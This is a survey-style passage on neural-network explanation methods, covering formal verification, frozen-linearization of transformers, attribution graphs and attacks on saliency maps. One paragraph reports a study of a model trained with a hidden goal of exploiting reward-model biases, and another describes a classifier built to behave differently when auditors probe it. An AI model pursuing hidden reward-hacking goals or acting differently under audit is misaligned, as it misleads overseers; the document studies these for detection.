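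The experiments are more convincing than the guarantees. With k = 5 and σ = 1, the factor in the bound is 4.79. For the Nomao dataset, this gives a limit of about 1.09 on an error that can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing there. For Credit Approval, it gives 0.51, while the measured error was 0.007. The sampling theorem would also require about 2.9 million samples for a problem with 100 features and a tolerance of 0.1. Although MIP did better than LIME on Nomao, more than a fifth of the inputs that matched the original under its explanations got the other label.

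### How large a network a verifier can explain

Verifiers are programs that try to prove that a network's output stays the same throughout a region of inputs. Those used to explain image classifiers usually consider only small changes, such as a 5% change in each pixel's brightness. The guarantee is strict, but only within that region.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by freeing many features at once, but features that are safe to free separately may not be safe to free together. In the lender's linear model, the applicant scored 20 when a loan required 25. Suppose her income could be up to 8 thousand higher and her debt up to 4 thousand lower. Either change adds at most 4 points, which leaves her below 25, but both together could raise her score to 28. FAME therefore calculates linear bounds on the network's output and adds up the worst-case contributions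 of all the features it would free. If the bounds are loose, it may keep unnecessary pixels, so a slower exact verifier can check the kept pixels afterwards.

For a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, FAME followed by exact checks produced explanations of 114 pixels on average in 34 seconds. The previous best method, VeriX+, needed 160 pixels and 57 seconds. On one of the four networks tested, FAME's explanations were larger than VeriX+'s, though much faster to compute. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10.

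*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) explains a network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters, trained to resist small changes to its inputs. At this size, verifiers often run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample. When that happens, earlier methods keep the pixel being checked in the explanation. The paper's method instead labels the pixel "unknown" and lets it vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

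For three images of digits, the explanations covered 457 of the 784 pixels on average and took 74 minutes each, compared with about four hours for a standard explanation. The verifier had found a counterexample for 207 of those pixels, and it was unknown whether the other 249 or so had one. Explanations of color photographs took nearly two hours each. The digit explanations are correct but hard to use, because they include more than half of the image. Correctness alone is easy to achieve, since the set of all features is always a sufficient reason.

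Other researchers use logical solvers. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) guides the solver with the activations of neurons inside the network, and can explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not. Depth had been an obstacle. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), a related method's running time grew faster with the number of layers than did that of VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) handles larger models by simplifying the network, but it still depends on verifiers, which it describes as limited for state-of-the-art models.

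Guarantees for language models cover much narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modified a model of about GPT-2's size and verified one small circuit, with three connections, that closes quotation marks. The proof covers 1,280 specified prompts. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied simpler networks trained to stand in for a language model's layers and make its internal features readable. In five families of models, small changes to the input that hardly affected its meaning changed which of these features was dominant. Ladner and Althoff can certify an upper limit on how unfaithful such a replacement is under these changes, and training the replacement with verification in mind substantially tightens that limit.

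## The view that an explanation must follow the internal computation

The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A reasonable attribution would give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital". But the scores would be much the same whether the model identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or had memorized "Austin" from similar sentences. Predicting how the model will handle other cities requires knowing which it did.

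The fifth view is therefore that an explanation should trace the steps inside the network. The best argument for it comes from cases where the input gives little hint of why the model produced its output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit supposed biases in the programs that grade a model's answers during training, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When a user asked for a one-line poem, the model usually added such a verse. One internal unit representing these biases was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the topic. Suppressing this unit and related ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. Scoring how much each word of the request contributed to the output would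 not have revealed this goal.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. Three parts of these layers are nonlinear:

| Part | What it does | What researchers freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Combines information from different tokens, using weights that depend on the text | The weights |
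| Normalization | Divides each vector by a measure of its size | The divisor |
| Gated unit | Multiplies a linear term by a gate that depends on the input | The gate |

In each part, a linear term is multiplied or divided by something that depends on the input. We can run the network once on a prompt, record the weights, divisors and gates, and treat them as constants. The result is a linear function that gives exactly the same output for that prompt.

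For example, the Swish unit computes x·sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the gate. At x = 2 the gate is 0.88, so freezing the gate there reduces the unit to 0.88·x.

| x | Gate | True output | Output with the gate frozen at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.24 | −1.76 |

The match at x = 2 is no evidence of a match at other inputs, because a line through zero can match any function at any one point other than zero. Even at x = 2, the frozen coefficient is 0.21 below the unit's slope of 1.09, because it leaves out the effect of x on its own gate. The penalty in self-explaining networks is meant to reduce this same gap.

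Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this method to whole language models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the largest with 70 billion parameters. He froze all three parts and computed a matrix Ji for each token, so that the output vector is

y = J0·x0 + J1·x1 + … + Jk·xk

where xi is the vector for token i. The sum reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision. Ordinary gradients, computed without freezing, did not reproduce it.

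Each matrix for the smallest Llama model Golden describes has more than nine million entries, so nobody can read this explanation directly. He instead extracted the few directions that account for most of each matrix's effect and looked up the tokens closest to them. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", these tokens included "bridge", "highway" and "Golden", although the prompt doesn't mention the Golden Gate Bridge. In a pilot test, he used matrices computed for a phrase about the Golden Gate to alter how models processed unrelated prompts, and one model began describing a painting of the bridge. This suggests that the matrices capture something the network uses on other prompts too.

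The matrices still don't predict what happens when the prompt changes. Golden writes that they will be extremely different a short distance from the input. He considers this less important for language models because their inputs are separate tokens with nothing in between. But a reader may want to know what would happen if "Marin" were "Oakland", and answering that requires computing the matrices again.

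Freezing also requires choosing which part of a product to hold constant. Many of these models multiply a Swish unit by a second linear term. A simple case is Swish(x1)·x2, which is 1.76·3 = 5.28 at (2, 3). If we freeze the Swish factor, as Golden does, x2 gets all 5.28 and x1 gets nothing. If we freeze x2 and the gate inside the Swish unit, x1 gets all of it. Both attributions are exact, as were the two readings of the worker's pay.

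An earlier study shows how much information can end up in the frozen parts. In *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) rewrote image classifiers as W·x + b for each input, where b collects the network's fixed terms. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, the whole formula classified 92% of test images correctly, compared with 18% for W·x alone and 88% for b alone. The image determines which units are active, which changes b, so b contains most of the information behind the answer but doesn't attribute any of it to individual pixels. The models Golden studied mostly lack such fixed terms. In those models, the effect of "bridge" on how the network processes "Marin" is part of the matrix for "Marin".

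### Splitting products and passing through the softmax

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also follows the computation, dividing the output into shares and passing them back through the layers. Its original rules don't cover attention, where the network multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two later versions against leave-one-out effects, the changes in the output when one token is removed.

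The newer version, AttnLRP, splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product. This makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. For x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24 and the scores are:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computing (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, computing x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, setting a feature to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |
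| Shapley values with a baseline of zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |

This is the problem of the worker's pay again, now inside the network.

To test whether the order of computation matters in trained networks, You and colleagues built two small attention networks for handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, whereas identical explanations would give 1. The scores' correlations with leave-one-out effects were 0.07 and −0.07, which is close to no relationship.

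The order in which a computer multiplies three numbers is hardly part of the reason for its answer, even for someone who wants an explanation to follow the internal computation.

The second source of error is the softmax, the function that turns attention scores z1, …, zn into positive weights that sum to 1:

weight of token i = e^zi/(e^z1 + … + e^zn)

AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax using its slopes at the current scores. Suppose two tokens both have a score of 10, so each has a weight of ½. If removing the first token's information lowered its score to 0, its weight would fall almost to zero. The slope at equal weights is ¼, so a straight line predicts a fall of 2.5, but a weight of ½ can fall by at most ½. AttnLRP also has a problem when the input contains no evidence either way, so that all the scores are equal. The softmax still produces equal, nonzero weights, and AttnLRP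 spreads relevance over them.

The older version, CP-LRP, avoids the softmax by treating the attention weights as constants, which is the same freezing step as before. On single sentences from film reviews, its scores correlated at 0.52 with leave-one-out effects, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. The improvement came mostly from the middle and later layers. On full-length reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25, perhaps because longer texts contain more related words.

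These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two identical networks. Leave-one-out measures total effects, which in the table sum to 72 for an output of 24. Hiding a token can also create an off-distribution input, as You et al. acknowledge. So a low correlation shows that relevance propagation doesn't measure the effect of removing a word, but it may still be a reasonable way to divide the output.

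### How an attribution graph works

Golden's matrices connect the input to the output without showing the steps between. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) present a method for showing these steps as a graph. They developed it at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

They begin by replacing the parts of the network that are hardest to read. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes one token's vector at a time. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks using a much larger number of units, few of which are active at once. (They call these units "features", although they are inside the network and not part of the input.) Each unit reads from one layer and can contribute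 to the imitation of that layer and every later one:

ŷℓ = W1→ℓ·a1 + W2→ℓ·a2 + … + Wℓ→ℓ·aℓ

Here ŷℓ is the imitated output of the MLP block in layer ℓ, ak lists the activations of the units that read from layer k, and the W's are learned weights. Training minimizes the squared error of the imitation plus a penalty on active units. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units, and about 235 of them were active on an average token. People label a unit by looking at the texts that activate it.

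Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. Its outputs often differ from the original model's, so for each prompt the researchers freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at the original's values and add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original. The result is a local replacement model, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes as identical to the original "but only on the given input".

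This exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that had learned nothing would match too, because the error terms would supply everything. Error terms are themselves unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a garbled request for malware, error terms made up nearly everything on the garbled words, and they couldn't find where the refusal came from.

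The next step is to draw the connections. If unit s has activation as, its contribution to a later unit t is

As→t = as·ws→t

where ws→t adds up all the linear routes from s to t through the frozen network. The contributions to a unit, including those from the input tokens and error terms, sum exactly to its total input. The unit then passes this total on if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise.

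That threshold can create interactions between inputs that the connection strengths don't show. Suppose a unit that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a "Texas" unit, 3 from a "capital" unit and 1 from an error term, and its threshold is 5. The total is 6, so the unit is active and outputs 6. Without "Texas", the total would be 4, which is below the threshold, and the unit would output zero. The connection from "Texas" has a strength of 2, but removing it reduces the output by 6. The graph accurately divides the unit's input among its sources, but it doesn't directly give the effect of removing one.

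A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it to the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 connections. The researchers then group similar nodes by hand under labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

Finally, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in the original model. For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin", one through "Texas" and one direct. When they suppressed the "Dallas" units, the "Texas" units became less active and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" units' activity with that of "California" units taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". So the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut, which can't be distinguished using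 scores for the words alone.

An addition problem shows even more clearly where the features of the input interact. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. Intermediate units responded to particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The network needs this intermediate step because each unit's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. A unit that responded to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both equal 5, would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not.

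An intervention test also supported the last-digit path, though with some odd results. Suppressing the units for the 6 in 36 changed Claude's answer from 95 to 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the units for the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

### How well the graphs match the original model

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

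Without prompt-specific corrections, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made this test fairly hard by choosing only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, a replication by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, reports 59% token accuracy for its best transcoder. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gave a figure of about 50%.

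Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the paper's own prompts about how AI agents use memory. This result supports the paper's conclusions about those prompts, but doesn't show that transcoders have become twice as faithful in general.

Matching each layer closely doesn't guarantee that the whole model behaves the same way, because small errors can build up. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with methods that keep the original neurons but use fewer of them. The transcoders' errors on individual layers were within the range of the neuron-based methods' errors, but the transcoders' final predictions were substantially further from the original model's. The paper also argues that many transcoder units are "neurons in disguise", which makes the extra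 network harder to justify.

Other groups have reproduced and extended the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath review replications by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3, which handles both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to an image generator and checks the graph's predictions by removing units' contributions from the original model, because a graph can be internally consistent and still misdescribe the network.

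### What frozen attention hides

The most obvious objection is that freezing attention removes part of what needs explaining. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph correctly traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model retrieved that word and not another. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

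The reply is to explain the attention scores as well. Before the softmax, each score is a product of two vectors, one from the token that is looking for information and one from the token that might supply it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both vectors as sums of interpretable units, ui and vj, so that

score = Σi Σj ui·M·vj

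where M is a fixed matrix. Each term shows how much one pair of units raises or lowers the score. (The full sum also includes terms for errors and fixed parts.) In the example about Aunt Sally, the important pairs combined a search for names in general with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" units for "Sally" in the relevant parts of the attention layers, Claude predicted common aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the important pairs involved units that marked an answer as correct.

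This is a good reply, but it again requires reporting a large number of interactions. If 200 units are active on each of two tokens, there are 40,000 pairs for every attention score between them. The softmax also makes each token's weight depend on all the scores, so explaining why one token got a high weight may require explaining why the others didn't, and Kamath and colleagues still have to find such effects by hand. To keep track of attention, they also switched to a different kind of unit, so the contributions passing through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

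Researchers are trying to make this more manageable. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which the model compares tokens into a few interpretable parts, and find that attention scores are high when the two tokens' features line up within them. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers graphs for a small Qwen model. These graphs have interpretable units for attention as well as for the MLP blocks, and use a method from a group called OpenMOSS.

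### The right output by a different route

A more basic objection is that a replacement can produce the right outputs through different steps from the original model's. Suppose one layer of the original model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" and a later layer gets from "Texas" to "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder could use a single "Dallas" unit that writes "Texas" into the earlier layer's output and "Austin" into the later one's. Both layers' outputs would be correct, but the graph would show a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" where the model had taken two steps.

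*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a 2026 conference, tests a transcoder on a small logical model whose true computation the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps. The penalty on active units encourages this, because one active unit is penalized less than two. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders of different designs sometimes lead to very different explanations of the same behavior.

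*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general objection that an attribution graph first of all explains the substitute model, and that matching outputs can't distinguish between two mechanisms that behave alike. It also gives the best reply, which is that researchers measure the effects of interventions on the original model. Claude, not the transcoder, answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" and "California" units had played no part in Claude's computation, swapping them would be unlikely to produce the right capital.

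We think that reply works for the main steps of a well-tested example, but not for every connection in a graph. With attention frozen, changing a unit is nearly certain to have the predicted effect on the units directly connected to it, so only effects further along are informative. The researchers also usually changed whole groups of units, often by more than switching them off, and chose the layers where the effect was largest. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

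Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one unit on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first unit from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the predicted sizes of the effects could become badly wrong.

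*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a proposed remedy in which the transcoder is trained to match the original layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. This would penalize a "Dallas" unit that wrote "Austin" directly if the original layer responded only to "Texas". It would also make the transcoder better at predicting the effects of small interventions. Swapping Texas for California is a large intervention, so researchers would still have to test it on the original model.

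## Whether an unstable explanation is a wrong one

An explanation of one prediction may not fully apply to a slightly different input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested this by adding faint random noise to a picture of a handwritten digit. The noise changed the classifier's probability for its predicted digit by at most 0.0001, but the explanations from several popular methods changed visibly.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) treats instability as a defect and argues that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. It gives two reasons. An explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly the same throughout that area. People may also want to use the explanation in place of the model for nearby inputs, which works only if the explanation doesn't change much from one input to the next.

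The opposing view is that a faithful explanation has to change sharply where the function bends sharply. Suppose two applicants each have an income of 60, and the lender's unit is max(0, x2 − 0.4·x1). The first owes 23.9 and the second owes 24.1, so the unit outputs 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The gradient is (0, 0) for the first applicant and (−0.4, 1) for the second. Another $100 of debt would leave the first output unchanged and raise the second by 0.1, so both gradients are right. An explanation that gave both applicants the same slopes would be wrong about at least one.

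### Measuring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure instability with a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖/‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of scores at x, and the maximum is over all inputs x′ within distance ε of x. A lower value means a more stable explanation. When the features are categories, tiny changes make no sense, so they compare x only with real examples from the test data. This version is weaker but much easier to compute.

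For the two applicants, the gradient changes by 1.08 over a distance of 0.2, a ratio of 5.4. If they owed 23.99 and 24.01, the ratio would be 54, and it grows without limit as the debts approach 24. A correct gradient therefore gets the worst possible stability score wherever a ReLU switches.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of the estimate is ideal, and they use it to compare methods. But methods report different quantities, and some of these change faster than others even when every explanation is exact. In the lender's linear model, the coefficients (0.5, −1) are the same for everyone, so their estimate is 0. The contributions measured from the average applicant change with income and debt, so their estimate is 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found self-explaining networks far more stable than other methods, but they compared the networks' coefficients partly with contributions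 of this kind, which may account for some of the advantage.

Random sampling can also inflate estimates of instability. Suppose a method gives scores that differ by 0.1 when it explains the same input twice. For two inputs 0.001 apart, the ratio of the change in scores to the change in input will then be around 100, even if the model is linear. A search for the neighbor with the largest ratio will tend to find such pairs. In the paper on self-explaining networks, LIME and SHAP used only 100 samples per explanation, so noise may have raised some of their instability estimates.

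### What the 2018 experiments found

The two papers use nearly the same procedure. For most methods, the researchers couldn't follow a gradient to the worst neighbor, so they used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each trial in light of the earlier ones. They allowed 200 trials per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* covers four kinds of task:

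| Data | Model | Search for the worst neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tables | Random forest | Any input within 0.1 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | Real defendants in a test set of about 600 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | Any input within 0.1 |
| Photographs | ResNet | The same, but only for a few images |

Small changes to the images affected every method on the digits. LIME was especially sensitive because it scores a few large patches, and a small change can move a whole patch in or out of the explanation. In general, LIME and SHAP were less stable than gradient-based methods. In one photograph of a bull mastiff, the worst change was almost invisible and lowered the probability of the correct breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different.

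These results show that instability is common, but most of them don't show where it comes from. A random forest's output jumps whenever an input crosses one of its thresholds, so a large change in an explanation might be correct. In a small artificial example, however, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighboring points. The network's nonlinearity must account for at least part of the difference.

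Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. They imagine a classifier that relies on the object in a photograph and also, inconsistently, on background noise. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to see the noisy pixels, but someone who wants to understand the objects needs the features the model uses consistently, so their explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

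That answer settles much of the disagreement, but it requires accepting that stability and faithfulness are separate goals. The second reader gets an explanation that, by design, leaves out some of what the model does.

### Changing the input but not the prediction

Random noise is a milder test of an explanation than changes chosen to disrupt it. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to an image that would alter the explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted label. Starting from the original photograph, they took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most changed the explanation, and kept every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. In one case, the network still correctly recognized a trailer truck, but gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients now all highlighted a cloud above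 it.

Untargeted versions of the attack were tested on 512 ImageNet photographs, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. Even after random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels were still in the top 1,000. That figure somewhat overstates the damage, because random changes left the overall shape of the maps much the same. The deliberate attacks, however, moved the highlighted area.

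The cause is curvature. If δ is the change in the input and H is the Hessian, the gradient changes by approximately H·δ. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient never changes. For a simple nonlinear score g(w·x), every feature's gradient changes by the same proportion:

(w·δ)·g″(w·x)/g′(w·x)

Many tiny changes can add up to a large value of w·δ. If w has length 1 and spreads its weight evenly over d inputs, changing each input by ε in the direction that increases w·δ gives w·δ = ε√d. This is about 388ε for a 224 by 224 pixel color photograph and 55ε for a 32 by 32 one. The difference fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that the small photographs in CIFAR-10 were harder to attack.

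In this simple model, the change that most affects the explanation would also most affect the prediction. In deeper networks, the directions of greatest effect can differ, which is why an attacker can change the explanation without changing the label.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new explanation in advance. They adjusted an image x′ to minimize

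‖φ(x′) − target‖² + γ·‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term pulls the explanation toward the target, and the second keeps the network's outputs nearly constant. In one example, a picture of a dog was altered so that its explanation resembled the one for a cat. For another picture, the target was an image of a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. The attack worked on six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, with 100 images for each, and it never changed the predicted class.

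Dombrowski and colleagues explain the instability geometrically. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. The more sharply the surface curves, the more a short step along it can turn the gradient. For smooth networks, they prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature multiplied by the distance traveled along the surface. That distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance between two images, so images that look identical can still have very different gradients.

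Ghorbani and colleagues argue that an unstable gradient explanation doesn't mean the method has failed. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and the two maps differ because the network is fragile.

This reply is right about faithfulness, but it doesn't make the maps useful. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a clinician who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an indistinguishable scan would have produced a map highlighting a different area, the gradient describes how the network responds to changes much smaller than any the clinician cares about. The attacks also mean that whoever supplies the image may be able to choose the explanation.

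### Changing the model where the explanation looks

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked explanations from the other side, by altering the model. They imagine a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and knows that a regulator will examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, and these often look quite unlike real data. The company can therefore train a detector to tell them apart and build a model that follows two rules:

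- If the input looks real, use the discriminatory classifier.
- Otherwise, use a harmless classifier.

To build the detector, Slack and colleagues made altered copies of real records and trained a random forest to tell the copies from the originals. Their discriminatory classifiers used only race or, for German credit applicants, sex. The harmless ones used an unrelated feature, which for COMPAS and a dataset about crime in American communities was an artificial one they had added to the data.

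| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME explanations in which the harmless feature took first place | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP explanations in which the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Agreement with the discriminatory classifier, model built to fool LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement with the discriminatory classifier, model built to fool SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

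For one COMPAS defendant, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and gave the artificial feature a coefficient of 0.42. The attack worked less well on SHAP. On the communities data, it hid the sensitive feature every time, but the altered model disagreed with the discriminatory classifier on a quarter of the test cases, so it had become less discriminatory. When the harmless classifier used two features instead of one, the attack's success rate against SHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the communities data. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which tends to spread the scores over several features when no single one explains the output.

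The LIME result is the clearest evidence that stability doesn't imply faithfulness. LIME ranked the same feature first for every COMPAS defendant in the test set, though that feature had no effect on any of their predictions. It had described the model's behavior on artificial inputs, where the harmless classifier made the predictions. Requiring more stable explanations wouldn't have exposed the deception, but querying the model on realistic inputs might have. When the detector couldn't reliably separate artificial inputs from real ones, both methods again ranked race first.

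### What smoothing costs

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a defense against attacks on the input. When computing the explanation, they replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus,

(1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz))

and leave the model that makes the predictions unchanged. A smaller β makes the curve smoother. Values around 1 worked well in their tests, bringing the explanations of manipulated images back toward the originals. Averaging gradients with SmoothGrad had a similar effect but took 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

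For the two applicants on either side of the ReLU's threshold, replacing the ReLU with softplus (β = 1) changes the gradients from (0, 0) and (−0.4, 1) to about (−0.19, 0.48) and (−0.21, 0.52). The explanations now nearly agree, but neither gives the effect of another $50 of debt, which is zero for the first applicant and the full $50 for the second. They better describe the average effect of debt rising or falling by several thousand dollars.

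A theorem of Agarwal and colleagues shows how smoothing produces stability. For SmoothGrad, and for continuous LIME, which gives the same explanation with enough samples, they bound the Lipschitz constant by

(largest gradient)/(2σ)

where σ is the width of the neighborhood. The constant is a little too small for some functions. For f(x) = |x|, whose gradient never exceeds 1 in size, the averaged slope changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero. But the dependence on σ is right: doubling the width halves the bound, whatever the model is.

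Wider smoothing therefore always looks more stable, even where it makes the explanation worse. The rippled line from earlier, x + 0.1·sin(100x), shows this. The second column gives the maximum rate at which its fitted slope changes, 1000·exp(−5000·σ²). The third repeats how well the fitted line matches the function around zero.

| Width σ | Fastest change in the fitted slope | Share of the output's variance that the line reproduces |
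|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 995 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 607 | 89% |
| 0.03 | 11 | 18% |
| 0.1 | Almost 0 | 67% |
| 1 | Almost 0 | 99.5% |

As the width increases from 0.001 to 0.03, the explanation becomes about 90 times more stable while its fit collapses. The fit recovers at larger widths. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise notes that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce their faithfulness, but that stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. It adds that minimizing sensitivity alone leads to a constant explanation. For example, a lender that gave every applicant the explanation "income 0.5, debt −1" would have perfectly stable explanations, whatever model it used.

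*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) describes this trade-off more generally. It proves that an explanation's stability depends on the model's stability, so a stable model already gives stable explanations. Smoothing makes an unstable model's explanations strictly more stable but may make them less faithful. The paper proves that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and reports supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network designs.

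How much faithfulness is lost to smoothing depends on what counts as faithful. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compares smoothed maps with the original gradient and finds that they become less alike as σ grows. By this standard, any smoothing makes a map less faithful. A reader who wants to know the effect of larger input changes could reasonably call the smoothed map more faithful, provided that its author states the smoothing width and the fit is good.

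The same study trained two networks on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and found that smoothing made their maps more similar. This is useful to someone looking for patterns that don't depend on the particular training sample, but less helpful to someone choosing between the two networks, whose explanations ought to differ if the networks rely on different pixels.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes smoothing as replacing the network with a surrogate, and measures the resulting "explanation gap". It notes that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. A noisy map may therefore show this reliance accurately, and smoothing the map would then hide it.

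### Making the model smoother

The alternative is to change the model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) relates the stability of explanations to how fast the model's output can change. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz if, for at least a given share of nearby pairs of inputs, the outputs differ by no more than L times the distance between the inputs. The stability of the explanations is the share of nearby pairs whose explanations differ by no more than λ times that distance.

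The argument is simplest for methods that remove one feature at a time. These methods score a feature by taking the output with the feature minus the output without it. If we move the input by a distance r, each output changes by at most L·r, so the score changes by at most 2·L·r. With d features, the whole list of scores changes by at most 2√d·L·r. SHAP's scores are averages of such differences, so the same limit applies, provided the model is also smooth on inputs with some features switched off.

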